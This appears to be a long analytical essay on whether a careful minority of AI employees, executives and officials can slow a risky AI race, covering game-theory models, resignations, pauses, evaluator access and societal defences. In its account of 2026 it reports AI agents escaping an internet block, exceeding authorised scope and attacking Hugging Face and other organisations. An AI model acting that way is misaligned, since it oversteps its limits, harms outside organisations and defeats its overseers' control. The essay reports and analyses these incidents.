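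The researchers then added people who always used a different name. In the five groups where this committed minority was below 25%, it failed. The largest of these minorities was 21% of its group. Across the five groups, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where the minority was between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the other members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

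Centola and colleagues warned that the 25% tipping point is not universal. In their theoretical model, it depends on how many past encounters people remember when they choose a name.

A more serious obstacle to applying the result to AI is that nobody in a naming game gains by holding out. Once most people use the new name, anyone who keeps the old one loses money. In a race, the last developer still skipping precautions may gain the most, because everyone else has slowed down. The early stages also differ. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that in collective action problems, those who move first are often worse off for it, even when people share reasons to change. In Schelling's terms, the experiment tests how people get from one stable outcome to another, but careful development may not be a stable outcome.

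The careful minority's opponents may also include committed members. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks in the Presence of Competing Committed Groups* describes simulations in which the tipping point disappears once enough people are permanently committed to the existing view. Further recruits to the new view then bring only gradual gains. Some AI executives and officials are at least as committed to speed as others are to caution.

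The experiment is a better guide to the parts of AI development that are conventions, such as which tests researchers expect to see in a safety report. A company gains little by inventing its own format when everyone else uses a standard one, and a determined quarter of the field might well get a better format adopted.

### Whether AI development is really a race

All the race models assume a prize for getting ahead, but it may be smaller than people think. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists ways the winner might not take everything, such as several developers reaching advanced AI at nearly the same time or spies stealing the winner's methods. Open-weight models already follow the leaders within months, so a company that cuts its precautions to arrive first might not keep its advantage for long.

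People will race for a prize they believe in, even if it doesn't exist. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes several American politicians who cite a race with China as a reason to move fast. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whatever China intends, statements like these give Chinese officials a reason to believe that the United States is racing.

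A recent experiment suggests how such beliefs might affect people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but built up a risk of losing everything, which reached at most 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

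The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later analyses, the odds of a participant choosing the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just chosen it. Participants were also more likely to choose it when they were behind. These last two findings are weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned to test them. Winning or losing a little money is also very different from running an AI company. Still, if executives behave similarly, telling them how dangerous the technology is may change their behavior less than showing them that their rivals are being careful.

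### Whether customers reward care

Another objection is that careful companies may win the race because customers prefer products that work. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, argued that AI systems need at least some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world, so a company that neglected those kinds entirely would have few effective products to sell.

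In the model that Cimpeanu and colleagues used, customers who discover that a developer skipped precautions buy from its rival instead. In one of their settings, a careful developer and an unsafe one compete each round for a market worth 4. Precautions cost 1, and the unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast. If customers never find out, the careful developer earns 0.6 a round and the unsafe one 2.4. If they find out half the time, the careful developer earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 1.2. The careful developer earns more once the chance of discovery passes 37.5%.

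This works for ordinary sales in a long race. In the short race, the final prize is worth 100 a round to a developer that wins it at the safe pace, so a market worth 4 hardly matters. It also works only if customers can see the fault. They will notice if an AI system deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether it has a small chance of escaping its developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many harms from AI fall on people who are not customers, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. It finds little evidence so far on whether the voluntary safety measures adopted by several companies work in the long term.

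### Disaster hurts the winner too

Self-interest alone may not stop the race, even though a company would not benefit from causing human extinction. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is worth nothing to the winner, yet teams still cut their precautions because each accepts some extra risk in return for a better chance of winning.

How much risk a careful minority accepts depends on what it would lose by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines this for two countries that can either race or agree to a moratorium. If the outcome is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing lowers the chance of a safe outcome to 85%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a disaster is worth 0 to both countries, that they are equally likely to win if they make the same choice, and that a country that races alone always wins.

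If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. Each country can then expect 0.5 if both pause, but 0.85 if it races while the other pauses, so both will race. If W is only 0.2, each gets 0.9 when both pause, and racing alone would lower that to 0.85, so neither has a reason to break the moratorium. But if one country expects the other to race, it gets 0.68 by pausing and about 0.77 by racing, so it races too. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

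Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a more elaborate model of two profit-seeking firms. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk does not fall as the gap widens. If the danger is low, the firms can only race. If it is high, racing is unstable, but the firms can sustain pacing, holding back to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

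A competent minority could do most in the intermediate range. If racing and pacing are both stable, a few trusted people with no power over anyone might move everyone from racing to pacing by showing each side that the other is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

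Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot react to one another. AI companies make new choices every month, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to reality on this point. But it has only two firms, and an arrangement among four or five would be harder to monitor.

The firms in that model also know how dangerous their systems are. Real executives disagree about this, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If a company thought the danger was slight, its rivals would have to persuade it, outrun it or get a government to stop it.

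## What small groups have changed in AI since 2023

Since 2023, employees, directors, chief executives and officials have all tried to make AI developers more careful. Their record is a more direct test of premise 3, that the few can act on their judgement, than any model of a race. They have often won a delay, a disclosure or a new rule of conduct. As far as outsiders can tell, none has made a frontier developer permanently give up a system it wanted to build.

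### Ten worried employees

Ordinary employees have the least power. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris considers what ten of them could do at a company that mostly ignores the risk of misalignment. He imagines that the company, like many start-ups, lets people do whatever they take the trouble to do, and that the ten have 3% of its computing power. They can do some safety work as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. He thinks ten such people are much better than none, and could substantially reduce the risk if they were really thoughtful about it.

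People outside the company could also prepare research for the ten to use, since Shlegeris expects far more worried people outside it than inside. If the careless company is well ahead, he thinks careful companies behind it should perhaps prioritize this research over making their own systems safer. If several other companies are level with it, the ten should concentrate on keeping their own company from causing a catastrophe, and leave research that benefits everyone to people elsewhere.

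Several readers thought Shlegeris had allotted the ten people too much computing power. One calculated that ten people among about 1,000 researchers might expect 1%. That reader had nevertheless persuaded Shlegeris to go as high as 3%, because managers who don't care about misalignment might still see the point of some requests, such as monitoring how staff use the company's models. Rohin, a commenter who drew on experience at Google, would lower the figure to about 0.3%. The ten would not be training more capable models, which takes the most computing power, and the company presumably values their work less than other researchers' work, since otherwise the others would already be doing it. But Rohin didn't think the figure mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

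Rohin's main objection was that almost anything useful disturbs other people's work, and that even finding out what the company is doing means interrupting busy people. Another reader agreed, and added that most systems in a hurried company only just work, so the benefit of any change has to justify the risk of breaking them. One reply was that Google's systems are more complicated than most. Rohin allowed one exception, saying the ten could review the actions of the company's own AI systems afterwards with only a little disruption.

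The ten could also lose what position they have. Managers might decide that worried people cause problems and stop hiring them, or keep teams so separate that the ten can't see what other teams are doing. If AI systems take over most of the research, a small trusted group could build the most dangerous system without telling anyone else.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rohin thought ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve little but a well-chosen ten might achieve something, and a defender of the scenario conceded that some of the ten would need unusual political skill. Nobody in the discussion claimed the ten could stop the company from building what it wanted.

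### OpenAI's promise to its alignment team

One of these readers suspected that 3% of a company's computing power was more than OpenAI had ever promised its own alignment team. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, to work out within four years how to align systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over the four years.

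That was a share of a fixed amount, so it would have shrunk quickly relative to the whole. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it had at the start is about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received the share of computing power it was promised. OpenAI would presumably have employed some alignment researchers anyway, so the promise may have changed little except who applied for the jobs.

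Sutskever and Leike started from a much stronger position than the ten people in Shlegeris's scenario, with a founder in charge and a public commitment from the company. They still had to compete for chips with colleagues who were building products, and they had no way to enforce the commitment.

### Resignations and letters

If a few careful employees are so valuable, perhaps they should stay at their companies. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though he thinks this does not apply to Anthropic, where many others would carry on the work. Most of the departing employees he had talked to left because they disliked working at their company and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another reader counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee in the discussion had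 distrusted the company's leaders but had not left over its safety policies, and thought many of the policies safety people ask for are mostly for show.

Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 clearly changed how the company treated former employees. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and stopped threatening to take back shares, which it had little reason to do before the publicity. The change made it easier for later employees to speak out but did not alter what OpenAI was building.

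Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had a wider but vaguer effect. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says he thinks it brought concern about AI safety into the mainstream. But both companies Coxon accused are still building more capable systems.

Employees can also protest without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter was public from the start, unlike Szilard's petition of 1945, and two months later the chief executive of Anthropic adopted its phrase. He gave his own reasons, so the letter's influence is hard to measure. Its main effect may have been to show executives that their staff would support them if they slowed down.

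Safety researchers disagree about how openly they should speak while they work at AI companies. Some think an internal memo changes more minds than an interview, and that embarrassing the company makes senior managers less willing to listen to safety staff. Others reply that cheerful interviews give the public the false impression that scientists have things under control. Both sides have a point, but only researchers who speak publicly can reach voters and legislators.

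Employees who speak up also depend on managers who can dismiss them. In October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #190* that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers without giving a good explanation. The firings may have been justified, but if a company has only ten such people, losing three is serious whatever the reason.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The most effective threat to resign so far came from OpenAI employees who wanted their chief executive, Sam Altman, back. The board had dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, which was legally sufficient.

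More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats, including Sutskever, who had by then changed sides and signed the letter.

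Altman was running OpenAI again by December 2023, as he would have been if the board had not fired him, so the directors mostly changed the membership of their own board. They might have done better by explaining their reasons to the staff on the first day. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company, said the dispute was not about a particular safety question, so it is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous project.

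The episode is still awkward for Burja and Lerangis's advice to become the decision-maker, because the directors already had that role. Their authority depended on employees who could leave for another company, and an investor was ready to hire them. A board that wanted to halt a dangerous project would face the same problem unless most of the staff agreed.

### The pledge to pause and the pauses of 2026

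Anthropic's leaders had firmer control of their company, and in February 2026 they used it to loosen a restriction on themselves. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing AI, Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Perhaps Anthropic would have broken the old pledge anyway the first time keeping it required a large sacrifice. If so, it was being more honest about what it would do, but rivals could no longer count on it to pause unilaterally.

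Both leading companies nevertheless held something back during 2026:

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Shelved in September |
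| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the company's pauses in August, which came about a month after it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. On 20 September an agent in training got round a block on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Eight days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

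The pause and the shelving did not last long. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November. Judging by the version numbers, OpenAI delayed its next Astra by a month or two.

Almost any company might have paused after failures like those of the summer, if only to limit its liability. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a few people acting on their judgement, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. The decision to hold back Mythos is similar evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

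### A chief executive asks for a slower race

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as those agents but more capable might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

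Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei wanted AI development to slow down, not stop. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

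Rivals responded quickly. Altman agreed and promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

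Altman also said that pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks, and OpenAI had paused some training in August. Amodei therefore probably didn't change Altman's mind about the danger, but he got Altman to make a specific public promise that critics could later hold against him.

Governments were much less welcoming. Alberto reports that President Trump refused a slowdown and that China's Global Times treated the proposal as an attempt to keep China out of AI governance. Alberto compares the position to Oppenheimer's with Truman and expects the governments to win. The comparison fits Amodei's second and third steps, which need governments, but it fits the first less well because a company can let in evaluators without anyone's permission.

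Some critics objected to Amodei being the one to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race might benefit the company in the lead, which is a good reason for rivals and officials to want checks that Anthropic does not control, though it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere.

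### What became of the outside evaluators

Anthropic was the first to give its evaluators inside access. In October it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of how models work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

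OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

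Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

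Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that also limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

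Even when an evaluator has generous access, the public cannot check what it found. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before Amodei's pledge and was separate from the new programme. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the study harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a good reason, but the public still has to trust METR on the most important points.

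ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was uncomfortable for the company because Amodei had published his call for a slower pace while METR was doing the work. Outsiders would probably not have learned of the speedup without METR's access, but that access did not slow anyone down.

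### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow itself down. It would start training its next model in January instead of November, or later if its safety work was not ready. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to make future models more capable. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

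The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once AI systems are improving themselves, they would reach the level he fears after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he asked for in September.

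Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the separate problem that outsiders cannot see the delay. Only Anthropic knew the original date, and it alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. In October, before it sold shares to the public, the company told investors about a delay of more than a month, and on 9 November it released new versions of two models. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's team inside the company could in principle check the dates.

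Anthropic seems to have lost little commercially so far. Even so, it did more than the February policy required, and it acted without waiting for OpenAI to promise the same.

### Agreements between governments and companies

In September Trump refused a slowdown but accepted some milder measures. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

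Amodei and Altman had already promised to use outside evaluators, so the accord mattered more for the companies that had not. It also gave critics and officials a second promise to cite. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said their work supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI cited the accord because it is easier to satisfy than Altman's promise. If he is right, a weak agreement between governments and companies can give a company an excuse to retreat from a stronger promise.

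On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to oversee the accord as head of a "Super Intelligence Force". It is unclear how much power Clayton will have over a company that breaks its commitments, since the accord contains nothing he can enforce.

A few officials also opened communication with China about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called it simply an AI dialogue in its own statement. The two governments could use the channel to stop an accident from turning into a military crisis. But it does not oblige either to slow down, and it is less than Bohr hoped talks with Stalin would achieve.

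State officials have gone further than the federal government. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and then asked a small panel of experts what the state should do. In September 2025 he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Illinois has passed its own law. The leading companies already published safety rules, so the main change for them is that a state can now punish them for leaving things out.

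Disclosure laws are easy to satisfy on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy separate, and he suspects a reluctant company could easily game a required risk report. Lawsuits may worry companies more. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state has not yet proved this in court, but a judge can order a company to do things the accord does not require of its signers.

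### Whether incidents or arguments moved people

Most of these decisions came soon after something went wrong. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, but no frontier developer agreed. In 2026 OpenAI paused twice within weeks of discovering what its own agents had done. Altman made his promise about evaluators after the details of the Hugging Face attack became public, and Amodei gave that attack as one of his two reasons for changing his mind.

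Anthropic's delay in November is the best counterexample, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. But Anthropic's own models had broken into three organisations earlier in the year, so its leaders had already seen the danger. Arguments seem to have mattered most in deciding what people asked for once they were alarmed. Evaluators had been asking for better access for years, so when executives wanted to show that they were taking the danger seriously, they already had a request they could act on.

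This is a fragile way to make decisions about a technology that might do irreparable harm. It works if minor accidents come first and resemble the major ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave the industry an early warning because they were misaligned enough to frighten people but too weak to do much damage. A more capable system might hide its intentions until it no longer needed to.

The record also suggests why small groups get delays and disclosures more easily than a halt. An executive can order a delay alone and end it when it becomes too expensive. A disclosure embarrasses a company somewhat, but the company usually keeps its place in the race. In November, for example, OpenAI published figures on how fast its models had become better at predicting text, asked its rivals to do the same, and suggested using the figures to pace development. Companies could then see whether their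 rivals were slowing down, which should help them trust one another. A company that stops, however, loses the market to those that continue. Anthropic's leaders acknowledged this when they made their pledge to pause depend on their lead.

### The case that restraint is working

Someone more optimistic could describe 2026 differently. Agents escaped and attacked another company, but nobody died, and within five months both leading developers had paused some training and let in outside evaluators, and one had withdrawn a planned product. The two most powerful governments had agreed to talk about AI incidents. US federal law required none of this, and it didn't depend on most of the public understanding alignment. A few dozen people did most of the work, and with only two companies involved, each could monitor the other.

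Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests how a few can influence the rest. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and says it works best for the leading company but also works for others. The promise of evaluators spread quickly between rivals, though OpenAI adopted a weaker version. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence too.

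Premise 3 is partly true, as the optimists say. The heads of AI companies can act on their judgement for weeks or months despite their rivals, and several have. But if the safety work takes 12 to 24 months, all the delays of 2026 were much too short. The longest, four months for Mythos, held back one model while development of others continued. According to METR, Anthropic was also working about twice as fast as in 2025, so a six-week delay may save less research time than it would have a year earlier.

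The companies also made most of these decisions while they were growing quickly and under investigation, when caution required fairly little sacrifice and recklessness looked likely to hurt them. A harder test would be a long delay when no recent incident justifies it and a rival is about to take the lead. Anthropic may face a similar test in January, if its safety work is not ready and OpenAI's newest models are selling well.

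## What a competent few cannot provide: defences across society and public consent

Suppose the leading AI companies had learned to align their systems and could hold back without losing to a rival. A small hospital could still lose its patients' records to a criminal with an open-weight model, because nobody there had installed the update that would have kept the criminal out. People could also reasonably object to a few executives and officials deciding everyone's future, even if they decided well. Both problems count against premise 4, the claim that the rest of society would have nothing essential left to do in this situation.

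### Defences outside the AI companies

A developer can make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests, or by letting people use it only through the company's own servers. Society can also prepare so that whatever models are available do less damage. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this second approach "adaptation" and compare it to preparing for a warmer climate rather than cutting emissions.

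One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or secrets. A company can make the attack harder to start by keeping its employees' contact details private, and less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents on the company's computers may mislead whoever buys the stolen files. The AI model's developer can't do most of this for the company.

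Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on AI models themselves to become less effective as training gets cheaper and more organisations can build the models. By 2024, twenty-nine organisations had used more computing power to train a model than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The French company Mistral had published some models without safeguards, and small teams could cheaply remove the safeguards from other models.

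Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and argue that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, because the difference depends on the rest of the user's plan. Email filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

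Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would help against misaligned AI, but they consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They reason that organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has behaved well in less important ones. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this, since nobody had given OpenAI's agents any authority there. But it supports their advice about defences, because better security at Hugging Face would have helped whatever the agents' motives were.

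*AI is not normal technology* suggests that people who see AI as a normal technology may be right about policy, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that defenders must not fall behind attackers.

The disagreement matters most for open models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour promoting them, because open models spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. They concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that changed course could not undo earlier releases.

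### Protecting a hospital from a cyberattack

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, describes the position of small organisations in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). Many hospitals and city halls cannot afford full-time security staff to install every update and check every setting. A few experts elsewhere can supply some of what they need, but not all of it:

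| Defence | Who can supply it | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair for a flaw in common software | The software's maker, perhaps with an AI developer's help | Everyone who runs the software |
| Filter for fraudulent email | A few security companies | Email providers and their customers |
| Warning about a new kind of attack | A government agency or an AI developer | Someone at each organisation who reads it |
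| Backup records and a plan for working without computers | Each hospital | The hospital's own staff |

The harm the slowest organisations can do depends on the type of attack. Suppose 90% of 10,000 hospitals install an update in time. If criminals attack hospitals one by one, defence is a sum task, and the other 1,000 hospitals are still vulnerable. If the attack is a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), defence is a threshold task. If each infected hospital would infect five others when none had the update, the formula for herd immunity implies that the worm dies out once more than 80% of hospitals are protected, so 90% is enough.

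A shared network is harder to protect. Suppose 50 clinics share a network, and an attacker who gets into any clinic can reach all of them. If each clinic independently has a 95% chance of installing the update in time, the chance that all 50 do is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Even at 99% each, it is only about 61%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same update can protect well against one attack and poorly against another.

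AI could reduce the security work each hospital has to do. Barak expects AI agents to act as round-the-clock security staff for small organisations, installing updates and watching for intruders. He also expects cheap programming to make software safer, because companies will no longer have to choose between fixing flaws and adding features. He thinks AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run, although attackers may adopt it sooner.

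If every hospital used the same AI security agent, a careful developer could protect them all, and the task would be much closer to a best-effort one. But a flaw in that agent would expose every hospital at once. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026) offers an encouraging precedent. Programs called fuzzers test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, and they have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly a tool for defenders, who had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping websites. The precedent also fits software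 companies better than hospitals, which mostly buy their software and cannot inspect or repair it.

A careful developer may not be able to tell whether a model is safe to release without knowing how well prepared everyone else is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes comparing the danger from a release with the harm that society can absorb. The danger depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it and where people use it. A model that is acceptable in a country with well-defended hospitals could therefore be unacceptable in a country without them.

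### Who would organise the defences

Experts have recently paid more attention to resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made resilience a separate area of research because gaps were appearing in prevention. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested.

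Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. Restricting a few AI companies takes one decision by the executive, whereas resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to get warnings and tools to schools, hospitals and power companies. They say the American government is bad at this because so many people can block a decision.

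This is also the main weakness of their proposal. They reject heavy restrictions on AI companies partly because they think defences across society would work better, but they also say the United States is poorly equipped to build those defences. They would answer that restrictions gain only a few months because open models are so close behind. If that is right, the government has to become better at ordinary policy whether or not it restricts the companies.

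Barak isn't sure that more time would help. Governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change, and he thinks the dangers of AI may be more like climate change, with gradual effects and bitter political arguments. If so, a year's delay would not lead hospitals to prepare.

### Losing influence without an attack

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a danger that does not require an attacker or even a disobedient AI system. They called it gradual disempowerment, and their argument goes roughly like this:

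1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and a government that lives on income tax does better when its citizens earn more.
2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more work. Organisations replace people because those that refuse fall behind their competitors.
3. As institutions come to need people less, strikes and boycotts lose their force. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content.
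4. Companies that profit from the change use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so people find it harder to protect their position through politics.
5. Eventually people can no longer change course, although every AI system has done what its owner wanted.

Careful laboratories alone would not stop this, because no step requires a laboratory to make a mistake. A company can replace its staff with a perfectly aligned system to cut costs. One developer could refuse to sell systems for that purpose, but its customers would probably buy from another.

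People might begin to lose influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams that combine people with AI assistants. People in these teams might adopt an assistant's distorted view of the facts, or act against their own values on its advice. If the teams were still more productive than everyone else, they could come to do much of the important work in ways people would not want.

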